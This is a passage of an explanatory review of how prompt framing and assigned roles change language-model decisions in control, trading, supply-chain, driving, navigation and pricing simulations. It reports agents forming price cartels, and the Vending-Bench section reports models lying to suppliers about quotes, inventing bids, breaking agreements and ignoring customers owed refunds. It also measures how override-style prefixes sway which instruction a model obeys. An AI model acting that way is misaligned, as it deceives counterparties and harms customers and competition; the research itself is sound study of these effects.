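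A prompt can also distort a model's estimate of the risk. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers how likely a proposed software change was to fail, and whether to accept it. In one condition, accepting a faulty change was treated as being as bad as rejecting a good one. In the other, it was treated as ten times as bad, and the prompt included an instruction to reject any change with at least a 9% chance of failing. The heavier penalty justifies rejecting more changes, but it should not affect the estimated chance of failure.

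The estimates changed anyway, by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Most of this was ordinary variation between replies to the same prompt. The change exceeded that variation by 2 to 7 points, and for DeepSeek the excess could have been chance. Oddly, three of the four reviewers gave lower estimates on average when failure cost more. The reviewers' decisions were also poor, with average costs per software issue of 1.4 to 3.7, compared with 1 for rejecting everything. Applying the same 9% rule to the estimates from the equal-cost prompt gave average costs of 1.0 to 1.13.

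This does not quite show that $d'$ fell, because the reviewers would have ranked the changes exactly as before if every estimate had dropped by the same amount. But Kudum and colleagues found that the estimates became less accurate on average. A controller that reports a risk of failure to its operator should not change the reported risk just because the stakes have changed.

Models can move the threshold too far even when they have a good reason to move it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had open-weight models judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them how common AI texts were. An ideal judge changes its odds by exactly as much as the stated odds change. Most of the models with assistant training changed theirs by more, while the versions without it changed theirs by less.

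Researchers can also move the threshold by altering a model's internal activations. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, did this to make four open models readier to act, then trained each model to imitate its altered copy. All four became readier to act, with no significant change in discriminability. On outside tests, accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and mostly fell or stayed about the same where it had been too ready, as expected if only the threshold had changed.

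On the study's own yes-or-no questions, though, most of the shift came from a preference for the word "yes", and the shift reversed when the researchers asked whether acting would be a mistake. A controller asked "Should the city shut?" could show the same preference, so an experimenter should also ask "Should the city stay open?"

Such a shift can come with more false alarms and lower discriminability. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) strengthened an activation pattern associated with fear in a model that inspects photographs of earthquake damage. The share of unsafe buildings it identified rose from 27% to 76%. The reported threshold and discriminability ($d'$) imply that the false-alarm rate rose from zero to about 36%. Discriminability fell by 0.49, but this fall is uncertain because the test covered only 65 buildings.

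### Trading agents with a risk slider

A trading agent repeatedly decides how much to risk, whereas refusing a request or flagging an email is a single decision. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) uses records of two fleets of trading agents, the first of which had 3,505 agents trading real cryptocurrency for 21 days. An earlier paper on that fleet, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (T.J., 2026), attributes the fleet's reliability to the software around the model as well as to the model.

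The results on risk come from the second fleet, several hundred agents that traded cryptocurrency contracts from June to August 2026. Each user set five sliders from 1 to 5, including ones for risk tolerance and trading frequency, and could describe a strategy in words. The agent chose its leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it. At a leverage of 5, a 20% price move against the position loses all of that money, and the exchange liquidates the position, or closes it by force, a little before then.

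Each step of the risk slider added 0.425 to leverage, or 1.7 from the lowest setting to the highest. When users named a leverage in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely. Recent price movement had no such influence. When Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had been moving in the previous 24 hours, median leverage was 5.0 in every group.

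| | Calmest sixth | Wildest sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical price movement in an hour | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median position | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

At a leverage of 5, a typical hour changes the value of the trader's stake by about 1.5% in the calmest group and 9% in the most volatile. A trader who wanted to keep risk steady would cut leverage sharply as volatility rose, but these agents kept the same leverage and took somewhat larger positions. The figures pool all the slider settings, so the most cautious agents may have made some adjustment.

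The exchange liquidated 205 of the positions, or 3.2%, and these accounted for 74% of gross losses. Of the 205, 128 belonged to agents that followed a momentum strategy (betting that recent price moves will continue) with the frequency slider at its maximum. These agents held roughly 11% of all positions, and about 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with just over 1% elsewhere. None of the 411 momentum positions with a lower frequency setting was liquidated. The combination was clearly a warning sign, but users chose their own settings, and those who wanted both momentum and constant trading may have differed in other ways.

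The developers also tried to make agents more careful by having them work out, before each trade, how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but their positions were the same size whether or not they stated it. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often (5.8% against 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think that stating the distance is a sign of aggressive intent, and conclude that the remedy is to enforce limits in code. The equal sizes are good evidence that the calculation didn't restrain the agents. The difference in liquidations is weaker evidence for any conclusion, because the developers didn't assign agents at random to state the distance or omit it.

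Barton and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their data. Most accounts used pretend money at live prices. The simulated exchange charged trading fees but ignored slippage (the gap between the quoted price and the price a trader actually gets) and the regular funding payments between holders of opposite positions. It also liquidated positions about half as promptly as the real exchange would have. On one day in July, a single model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, ran 86 of the 91 active agents. The data are observational, except for one result about which coins the agents' screen displayed. A slider setting can also act through the trading software as well as through the words in a prompt, so the slider is not purely a frame.

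Neither fleet showed any skill at predicting which way prices would move, which is close to the case where $d'$ is 0 and only the threshold matters. The most successful prompt template urged restraint, and its agents intervened least. Barton and colleagues call this result provisional. If it holds up, it matches what the formula for the best threshold predicts when acting loses money on average, and the agents could have achieved it without getting any better at choosing trades.

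### From refusals and trades to policy

The refusal study varied the prompts in a controlled way and had known right answers, but its models made isolated decisions. The trading record has long sequences of decisions with consequences, but nobody varied the risk slider experimentally, and there is no independent standard for how much leverage each trade should have had. Together, they suggest that a bold frame would mainly make a policy controller more ready to act, without making its actions fit the state any better. Neither study tested this, and evidence that a controller ignores volatility doesn't establish that its discriminability is equal under two frames.

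The inference plausibly holds in most cases, but the email personas make it doubtful that it always does. An experimenter could test it by giving a controller the same states under each frame and using an independent standard to judge which states need action. The states have to be the same because a mayor who shuts the city early will face different conditions in later weeks from one who waits.

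Suppose a new frame raised the mayor's hit rate from 0.80 to 0.90 while her false-alarm rate stayed at 0.20. Her $d'$ would rise from 1.68 to 2.12 and her threshold would fall from 0 to −0.22, and the two changes would contribute equally to the extra hits on the $z$ scale. If frames reliably produced changes like these, or larger changes in $d'$, across models and tasks, the inference would be wrong. For a graded choice such as leverage, the equivalent is a frame-by-state test. The inference would fail if cautious agents regularly cut their leverage as volatility rose while bold ones did not.

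## How shifted decisions change performance over a whole simulation

In a closed loop, each decision changes the state the controller responds to next, so a system prompt can also affect later decisions through earlier ones. A prompt that shifts each shutdown or order only slightly can make a large difference by the end of a run if the system amplifies early differences, or none if it damps them.

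### Why a small shift can fade, persist or grow

Consider an invented system in which a controller tries to close a gap $x$, such as surplus stock in a warehouse. Left alone, the gap grows by 20% per step. The controller's action $u$ reduces it:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t - u_t$$

If the controller acts in proportion to the gap, then $u_t = kx_t$, where $k$ measures how strongly it responds. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by $1.2 - k$.

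| How hard the controller acts, $k$ | Multiplier per step | Gap after five steps, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 59 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 2.3 | −1.1 | −161 |

The negative result means the warehouse has overshot from surplus to shortage, and each correction makes the next swing bigger. The gap shrinks only if $k$ is between 0.2 and 2.2, so the controller fails if it acts too little or too much.

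The same change of prompt can be disastrous or harmless, depending on the controller's default. If a restrained frame lowers $k$ by 0.2, a controller that started at 0.3 goes from a multiplier of 0.9 to 1.1, so the gap grows instead of shrinking. One that started at 1.3 goes from −0.1 to 0.1, and the gap practically disappears either way. The mayor's epidemic has a similar tipping point between a 50% shutdown, where it grows, and a 70% shutdown, where it shrinks. By the tenth round of infection, 100 cases become about 620 at 50% and about 28 at 70% (ignoring immunity, and assuming she never changes the level).

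A constant shift in a controller's actions leaves a lasting gap from its target, while the effect of a single error fades. If the controller with $k = 1.0$ once acts 10 units too strongly, the error shrinks to 2 a step later and 0.4 after that. But a frame stays in the prompt, so it may add 10 units at every step. The gap then settles at $-10/(k - 0.2)$, which is −12.5 for $k = 1.0$ and −100 for $k = 0.3$. The weaker controller ends up much further from its target because it does less to correct the extra action.

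Delay makes strong action more dangerous. If the controller can react only to the previous step's gap, the rule becomes $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t - kx_{t-1}$, and the upper limit for a stable $k$ drops from 2.2 to 1.0. The controller with $k = 1.0$ did almost perfectly without the delay, but with the delay, a gap that has been 100 for two steps swings forever between about 112 above the target and 112 below. Delays are normal in policy problems. For example, case counts lag behind infections, and goods arrive weeks after they are ordered.

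### A cautious supply chain

The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, has this kind of delay. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer form a chain, and in each round every firm decides how much to order from the next firm up. Only the retailer deals with customers. Orders tend to swing more the further a firm is from the customers, which supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect.

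Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, had language-model agents play 24 rounds under three prompts. The risk-averse prompt instructed agents to prioritize avoiding stockouts, keep inventories high and place large orders early. The risk-neutral prompt told them to balance the cost of holding stock against the cost of a backlog (orders a firm owes but hasn't shipped). The risk-seeking prompt told them to seek the highest reward, keep inventories low and order often. Customers wanted between 0 and 8 units per round, and deliveries took two or three rounds.

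The table shows the variance of each firm's orders as a multiple of the variance of customer demand.

| Firm | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 6.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Wholesaler | 74 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Distributor | 2,389 | 14 | 20 |
| Manufacturer | 54,216 | 109 | 246 |
| Manufacturer, with shared information | 378 | 6.3 | 112 |

These figures use variance, which squares differences and so makes the contrast look larger than it is. Measured by standard deviation, the manufacturer's orders varied 233 times as much as customer demand under the risk-averse prompt, 10 times as much under the neutral one and 16 times as much under the risk-seeking one. The effect is still very large. The conservative agents took the strongest actions because they ordered more to avoid stockouts.

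Wang and colleagues print a sample round from the risk-averse game that shows how this happens. By round 7, customers had never asked for more than 7 units. The retailer had 8 in stock but ordered 12 more as a buffer. The wholesaler, which had nothing in stock and owed the retailer 36, ordered 60. The distributor owed 160 and ordered 112, and the manufacturer then ordered 256. None of the three upstream firms could tell how much of an incoming order was real demand and how much was another firm's buffer. The manufacturer had 240 units in stock, more than the 228 it owed, but its recent shipments had peaked at 20 per round, the capacity limit, so ordering more could not have sped them up.

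The prompt worked in the sense that the retailer had not run short in any of those rounds, but the other three firms owed 424 units between them and the chain had lost 2,032 points. In a roughly comparable game with the same range of demand, a model with no assigned risk attitude lost 365 points over 12 rounds. The losses in the sample round match the backlogs exactly, so they don't seem to include the storage charge in the game's rules. If the charge was missing from every round, the agents never received the feedback that would have discouraged them from over-ordering.

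Wang and colleagues don't give the total cost under each prompt or the number of games they ran. The prompts contain ordering advice as well as an attitude to risk, so much of the response is the model following that advice. An operator who asks for a safety buffer is asking for larger orders, but an order of 256 units goes well beyond that request when customers never want more than 8.

Letting each firm see its supplier's stock, backlog and delivery times considerably reduced swings in the cautious and neutral chains. In the risk-seeking chain, it reduced the manufacturer's swings but increased the retailer's and wholesaler's.

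### One prompt, thirty different games

A supply chain can also amplify a model's inconsistency. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, call this the agent bullwhip. They ran a 25-week beer game 30 times with the same prompt and the same customer demand, and compared how much each firm's order in a given week varied between games. For firm $k$ in week $t$, the growth from one firm to the next is

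$$\Psi_k(t) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_r(q_{k,t})}{\operatorname{Var}_r(q_{k-1,t})}$$

where $q$ is the order and $\operatorname{Var}_r$ is the variance across runs. If $\Psi$ is above 1, the games differ more at this firm than at the one below it. In games played by Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, the retailer's orders were much alike from run to run, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely. The variation also grew over the weeks at the same firm, because a slightly different order in week 3 leaves different stock in week 6, and the agent responds to that.

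| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Customer demand can't explain these differences, because it was identical in every game. The orders still spread out when Long and colleagues held demand at exactly 4 units a week. Generating 10 or even 100 replies for each order and using the most common one didn't help either. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable rule for ordering. Using the most common reply can remove some of the noise from a single decision, but the supply chain magnifies the rest.

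GPT-5 mini's worst game cost 2.2 times its average under an unchanged prompt, so a game played under a cautious prompt and one played under a bold prompt could easily differ by a factor of two by chance alone. In the risk-preference study, chance could also explain the gap between the neutral and risk-seeking manufacturers (109 against 246). The risk-averse manufacturer's variance was about 500 times the neutral one's, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

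Long and colleagues also tested a prompt that replaced the goal of minimising total costs with minimising the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. Costs fell by 44% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for GPT-4.1 mini, but hardly changed for more advanced models. The new goal is much the same as the old one but names the two costs involved, which probably helped the weaker models by reminding them what to trade off. The change clarified the goal without specifying an attitude to risk, but it shows that one line of a prompt can change the cost of a whole game by almost half.

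### How hard to act, and when

Two controllers can impose equally strict measures on average and still get very different results. Suppose weekly cases rise by half in a week when the city is open and fall by half in a week when it is shut. The city starts with 100 cases and can shut down for at most two of the next four weeks.

| Order of weeks | Cases in each week | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shut, shut, open, open | 50, 25, 38, 56 | 169 |
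| Open, open, shut, shut | 150, 225, 113, 56 | 544 |

Both cities finish with 56 cases a week and the same average shutdown, but the second has had more than three times as many infections. Recording only the mean shutdown level would miss this difference between the two mayors.

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that language models can gain from the timing of their decisions. It presents a system for testing epidemic policies in which a language model chooses restrictions for US states, using standard epidemiological estimates and public-health protocols. To isolate the model's contribution, the researchers replaced it with a fixed rule that uses the same tools and sets stricter measures as transmission and severity rise. They then ran both versions in an independent simulation of Covid-19.

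| Who chose the restrictions | Mean intensity, from 0 to 1 | Reduction in hospitalisations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.485 | 21.4% |
| Language model | about 0.50 | 36.5% |
| Language model with lessons from earlier runs | about 0.50 | 39.3% |

The language model's restrictions were only about 3% more intense on average than the rule's, but they reduced hospitalisations far more. Memon and colleagues attribute the difference to when and where the model applied restrictions. That seems right, although average intensity doesn't show how much of the difference came from timing and how much from the choice of states. The comparison covers only one simple rule, and a better-designed one might do as well as the model. It also measures only hospitalisations, and two policies with the same mean intensity could still impose different economic costs.

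Memon and colleagues didn't vary the frame, so their study doesn't show whether a cautious prompt improves or worsens the timing of restrictions. It does show why timing matters, since a frame that raised a mayor's average shutdown by five points could do a lot of good if the extra restrictions came early, but very little if they came after the peak.

The "lessons" in the table are stored adjustments to the system's estimates, and they show how a fixed bias can become harmful when conditions change. One lesson, from the Omicron wave, lowered the expected effect of acting because further restrictions had achieved little. The lessons from that period raised hospitalisations by 12.1% overall when applied to a simulated first wave in five other states. Nevada accounted for about 80% of the net increase, and two of the five states did slightly better. A sentence such as "avoid overreacting" could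 plausibly cause the same problem, since it stays in the prompt after the situation that justified it has passed.

### Styles on a highway

The prompt's wording can affect a whole simulation without being applied at every step. In *ADRD*, a driving system by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), a language model writes the driving rules in advance, and the car then follows them without consulting the model again. One part of the system, the planner, receives a target such as conservative or aggressive driving and proposes tactics. Another turns the tactics into a program, and a third reads the record of any crash and suggests changes. The cycle then repeats.

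Under the conservative target, the planner should consider keeping or reducing speed first, then changing lanes, and speeding up or overtaking only when all safety conditions are met. This produced a fairly short and simple set of rules, while the aggressive target produced a longer set with more nested conditions. Zeng and colleagues explain that a driver in a hurry gets into more difficult situations, so the model has to add conditions to handle them. When they made traffic denser under the aggressive target, the longest chain of conditions grew from 10 to 34.

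However, the study compares the two styles only by the shape of their rules, and a rule's complexity doesn't measure its performance. It reports no crash rates or driving times for each style, so it can't show which one is safer or how much time the aggressive one saves. The safer style isn't obvious in advance, because the simulated car can't brake below 20 metres per second and, according to the planner's instructions, slowing down sometimes can't prevent a collision. A rule that always favours slowing down could therefore be more dangerous.

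When the model writes the rules in advance, the prompt's wording affects the program only once, as it is written. After that, the same traffic always produces the same response, and an engineer can inspect and edit the rules. Crash reports also lead to rules that avoid collisions under both styles, so repeated testing may remove part of the initial difference between them. But a bad tactic that never causes a crash in testing stays in the program for every later drive.

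### Roles in a maze

The cleanest closed-loop test of changed roles is a navigation task. In *A platform for investigating prompt framing as interface parameters in foundation models*, Tuladhar and Kinney-Lang (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, guide an agent from the centre of a 9-by-9 grid to one corner. About a quarter of the cells contained obstacles. The agent lost 1 point for every valid move and 10 for every bump into a wall or obstacle, and earned 100 for reaching the goal. It had up to 81 moves per attempt and ten attempts in each grid.

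At each move, the model received a description of the four neighbouring cells and a recommendation from a small learning program, then chose where to go. The program updated its recommendations based on the results of the model's moves. A role could therefore affect performance by changing both the current move and what the program later recommended. The model had no memory of earlier moves, so these effects could accumulate only through the agent's position and the program's recommendations.

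The researchers tested every role in the same 25 grids, with the same starting values for the learning program, so differences in grid difficulty do not affect the comparison.

| Role in the prompt | Result against plain instructions |
|---|---|
| Wheelchair control module, first responder or caregiver | similar or slightly worse |
| Theseus in a labyrinth | fewer successes, lower reward |
| Dolores, a character inspired by the series *Westworld* | more successes, higher reward |

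The results for Theseus and Dolores were statistically significant, though it isn't obvious from the characters which of them should be better at finding a corner. An operator would have gained nothing here by choosing the roles that sounded most relevant to the job.

In a follow-up, Tuladhar and Kinney-Lang kept the caregiver role but changed the person she was helping from an unspecified individual to a neighbour, classmate, friend, cousin, sibling, child or spouse. Success rates rose modestly, and the improvement was significant when she was helping her child. This effect counts as framing bias even though it improved performance, because the change carries no information about the grid. But with this many roles and only 25 grids, one significant result near the usual cut-off is weak evidence. Tuladhar and Kinney-Lang also reworded the instructions for the fictional roles to suit each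 story, so the character's name may not have caused the improvement.

Tuladhar and Kinney-Lang's experiment shows that a description of who the agent is can change how often it reaches the goal over a whole run, even with the same starting conditions, information and possible moves. They warn against reading the results as explanations of why a role helps or hurts. None of the roles included an instruction to be cautious or bold.

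### Bold and cautious traders

In trading, an aggressive style can do very well or very badly depending on which way prices move. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested four agent designs at live market prices in August and September 2025. Each agent decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold Tesla shares, shares in the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. The researchers describe HedgeFundAgent as aggressive and DeepFundAgent as more conservative. The table gives returns, with the maximum drawdown in brackets. The DeepFundAgent figures come from a majority vote of five models.

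| Asset | Buy and hold | HedgeFundAgent (aggressive) | DeepFundAgent (conservative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.9% (6.3%) | −29.2% (29.2%) | 8.6% (10.1%) |
| BioMarin | −6.9% (15.0%) | 23.7% (5.6%) | 9.5% (6.4%) |
| Bitcoin | 0.7% (12.0%) | −9.1% (11.1%) | −0.5% (0.5%) |
| Ether | 18.6% (20.2%) | 39.7% (14.6%) | 4.9% (13.0%) |
| Average return | 14.8% | 6.3% | 5.6% |

The two styles had almost the same average return, but the aggressive agent had much larger gains and losses. Its volatility was close to that of the assets, which suggests that it nearly always had a position and was often betting on a fall. The conservative agent's drawdown in bitcoin was tiny because it hardly traded it. Qian and colleagues write that agents consistently beat buying and holding, but on average neither of these two came close to doing so.

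These results are weak evidence about prompts because the two agents are different systems. HedgeFundAgent combines advice from sixteen specialised agents, some modelled on famous investors, while DeepFundAgent relies on a memory of its past trades. The researchers also infer the styles partly from how the agents traded, so the "aggressive" agent's volatile returns are unsurprising. The test was also very small, covering two months and four assets.

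HedgeFundAgent's results are identical to two decimal places with all five language models, on all four assets. Qian and colleagues attribute this to its many sub-agents, which they say even out the differences between models. It seems more likely that fixed parts of the system determined the trades, or that the entries come from a single run. Among the other agents, the design clearly changed what a model did. With the same news and prices, GPT-4.1 gained 41% on Tesla inside one agent and lost 39% inside another.

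The comparison illustrates why one good run can't justify an aggressive prompt. An aggressive agent would have looked excellent if tested only on ether and ruinous if tested only on Tesla. This kind of luck matters even more for agents that ignore volatility when setting leverage, as the cryptocurrency fleet did.

### When the other side reacts

The environments discussed so far mostly follow fixed rules. When several language-model agents compete, each agent's decisions become part of the others' state, so changing one agent's prompt can change how they all behave.

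Pricing is the best-studied example. Economists compare sellers' prices with two benchmarks, the Nash price and the monopoly price. At the Nash price, which is the competitive benchmark, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is higher and is what the sellers would choose if they belonged to one company. Two sellers can keep prices above the Nash level without communicating if each expects that undercutting would start a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the main concern of this research, which is that pricing agents may reach such prices without being told to collude.

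*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a market with two sellers, in which each unit costs 1 to produce. One of its prompts stresses protecting long-run profit, which in such markets generally leads an agent to keep its price high. The wording resembles ordinary business advice and never mentions the competitor. But a seller who cares about future profit has a reason to avoid a price war now that a short-sighted seller lacks, so the models' default patience matters here too.

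A short instruction can also push prices down too far. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of patient agents kept prices above the competitive level. When the researchers added a simple instruction to avoid collusion, without explaining how, prices fell to about $1.03 to $1.05, close to the cost of production and below the Nash price. The agents overcorrected, much like the controller with $k = 2.3$ in the invented example. A seller could have charged more and made a normal profit while still obeying competition law.

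Developers can also search for a wording that has the desired effect. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic procedure revised the agents' prompts over many trials. The resulting prompts made tacit collusion more stable than learning from past rounds alone did, and they also worked in markets that the procedure had not used. Such a prompt probably contains a strategy as well as an attitude, so its effect isn't purely due to framing. But a company that selected prompts only for profit could end up with a collusive one without intending to, though a regulator could read the prompt, unlike a set of trained weights.

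### Profit at any cost

The most extreme aggressive prompt in this literature comes from Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the prompt begins "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". The model buys stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

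Bolder play scored higher on Vending-Bench, which measures how much money a model makes. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs, according to Futurism, and it also formed a price cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance* (2026) reports that its successor earned less. Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, though less often, and the company found no cases of the deceptive or power-seeking behavior it had reported in earlier models.

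Later models returned to the rougher tactics. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that didn't exist, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. It was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints from customers who were owed refunds, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes.

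These reports don't test whether the prompt is responsible for this behavior. They compare different models pursuing the same goal, and none of the runs included an instruction to make an honest profit. Since Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were both trying to maximise their balance, the difference between them must come largely from the models. The prompt may still be necessary for the behavior, but only a comparison with a milder instruction could show how much it contributes.

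Whether lying to a supplier counts as obedience depends on how "whatever it takes" is interpreted. The phrase can mean great effort within the law or no limits at all, and most managers who say it to an employee mean the former. The bank balance doesn't show which meaning the model followed. Refusing a refund immediately leaves the balance higher than paying it would, while the lost customers and lawsuits that might follow in a real business lower the balance only if the simulation includes them and they occur before the year ends.

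## Why wording changes what the model decides

A frame doesn't change the case counts or the list of allowed shutdown levels, yet the mayor's decision may change with it. Three explanations are plausible:

1. Instruction following. Developers reward models in training for working out what people want from them, so a model may treat tone as evidence about the operator's goals. "Be bold" then conveys how much risk the council will accept.
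2. Imitation. Models learn from text in which certain kinds of people behave in certain ways. A role or an attitude may call up the whole pattern of behavior, including parts that nobody asked for.
3. Attention to evidence. The frame may change which facts in the observation carry weight. A mayor who has to worry about deaths may respond more to hospital figures and less to shop closures.

More than one of these can be true of the same prompt, but they make different predictions.

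| Explanation | If the council also states exactly how much risk it accepts | If two suppliers of test kits are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | The frame has little further effect | The frame doesn't affect the choice |
| Imitation | The frame still has an effect | The frame may affect the choice |
| Attention to evidence | The frame still has an effect if there are several facts to weigh | The frame doesn't affect the choice |

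### Tone as a clue to the operator's goals

In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) tested whether phrases such as "This is urgent" change which instruction a model obeys. They gave five open-weight models two harmless but contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work raises productivity and to argue that it lowers productivity. They placed one of 400 prefixes, averaging about eight words, just before the second instruction. The table shows how often the models obeyed only the second instruction.

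| Text before the second instruction | Obeyed only the second |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8% |
| Nonsense of similar length | 26.3% |
| Story, role-play or hypothetical | 37.8% |
| Emotional appeal, including urgency | 44.6% |
| Appeal to rapport or a returned favour | 45.4% |
| Claim of authority or direct override | 55.1% |

With no prefix, the models usually tried to follow both instructions. Meaningful prefixes raised the rate to 46.9% on average, but nonsense prefixes produced about half of that rise, perhaps because any text between the two instructions sets the second one apart. The rest of the rise depended on what the prefix said, and claims of authority had the largest effect. This fits the instruction-following explanation, because a claim of authority is evidence about whose wishes count.

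Other details fit this explanation less well. Some of the strongest prefixes, such as "Make this the sole focus right now", are plain instructions to prioritise one task and leave no tone to interpret. A reminder that the user had been patient was also among the strongest, although it contains no information about priorities. Several emotional appeals, such as one about not letting the user down, worked less than 11% of the time, well below the rate for nonsense prefixes.

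A prefix's position also mattered, with very little effect when it came before the first instruction. The results therefore reflect both the prefix's meaning and a tendency to follow the latest request. Geng and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. They also used no system prompt, which is where a policy controller's frame would be.

Training for human approval could produce similar results if it taught models to go along with whoever is speaking. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They added a claim for a wrong answer to factual questions that the models could answer correctly. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from a more credible source. A user's claim had about the same effect whether the model expected the user or only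 a private grader to see its answer. That is hard to explain as approval-seeking, but it fits a habit of treating the prompt as evidence.

Deference to the user seems hard to separate from a proper response to good information. On a mix of questions that the models had first answered correctly or incorrectly, Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. System prompts that discouraged deference to the user, without mentioning any other source, also made the models less likely to accept suggestions from a reliable source. A controller that ignored its operator's tone might therefore also ignore a good forecast, although a suggested answer to an exam question is very different from an instruction about how bold to be.

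### What a role brings with it

In the study by Ren and colleagues, a user's attitude to risk affected the choice of phone-case colour even when the prompt ruled out a colour preference. This is hard to explain as instruction following. Imitation explains it more easily, since bold people in the training text presumably choose bright things more often. Imitation could also explain why GPT-4.1 gambled more with a poor persona than with a rich one.

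Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give this idea a mathematical form. In their account, a model's behavior depends on how strongly the text so far suggests a concept $c$, such as a reckless persona. For a prompt $x$,

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(\text{not } c\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(\text{not } c)} + \log\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid \text{not } c)}$$

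The log odds of the persona after the prompt equal its log odds before the prompt plus the weight of the evidence in the prompt. As an invented example, suppose the log odds start at −4 and each sentence about boldness adds 2.

| Sentences about boldness | Log odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% |

Every sentence has the same weight, but the first adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 38. A small change of wording can therefore change the model's behavior a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the model started. This could be why a persona with the mild word "lean" kept every foraging agent at the safest location, and why the same sentence changes two models' decisions by different amounts.

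Bigelow and colleagues tested the account by giving small models up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, such as a narcissist's. The account's predictions for Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.98 with held-out results. But the formula works equally well if $c$ is a goal that the operator probably has, so the fit isn't evidence for imitation over instruction following. The persona tests also asked models whether they would say a given statement, which is different from making a decision.

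### Which facts carry weight

In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured changes in behavior separately from changes in accuracy. In one test, a model receives a claim and a fixed set of sentences. It decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or leave it unsettled, and names the sentences it relied on. The table compares Mistral 7B's results under a neutral prompt and under one that stresses evidence that refutes the claim.

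| | Neutral prompt | Refutation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted claims labelled correctly | 10.8% | 29.9% |
| Supported claims labelled correctly | 70.7% | 37.7% |
| Unsettled claims labelled correctly | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| All claims labelled correctly | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Leakage of irrelevant sentences into the evidence | 0.010 | 0.084 |

The refutation prompt made the model label more claims as refuted, but it lost more correct answers on supported claims than it gained on refuted ones, so its accuracy fell. In a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, a prompt that stressed contradiction raised the same model's accuracy from 62.4% to 71.0%, because the model found far more contradictions and did almost as well on the other cases. A frame can thus shift a model's answers in the same direction on two tasks but improve accuracy on only one. Qwen3 4B, which was already right about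 92% of the time under the neutral prompt, hardly changed under the refutation prompt.

The attention explanation predicts results like these, but the results don't establish it. The models gave the label and the evidence in the same reply, so the frame could have lowered their threshold for answering "refutes", and they could then have picked sentences to match. A stronger test would change one fact and measure whether the decision responds more under one frame than another. Kim and colleagues didn't do this, and they tested only three small models on benchmark questions.

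### One internal direction or two?

Researchers can't easily separate these explanations by observing behavior alone, so some intervene inside the model. Each layer of a model represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behavior in a chosen direction. It is often the average difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of texts.

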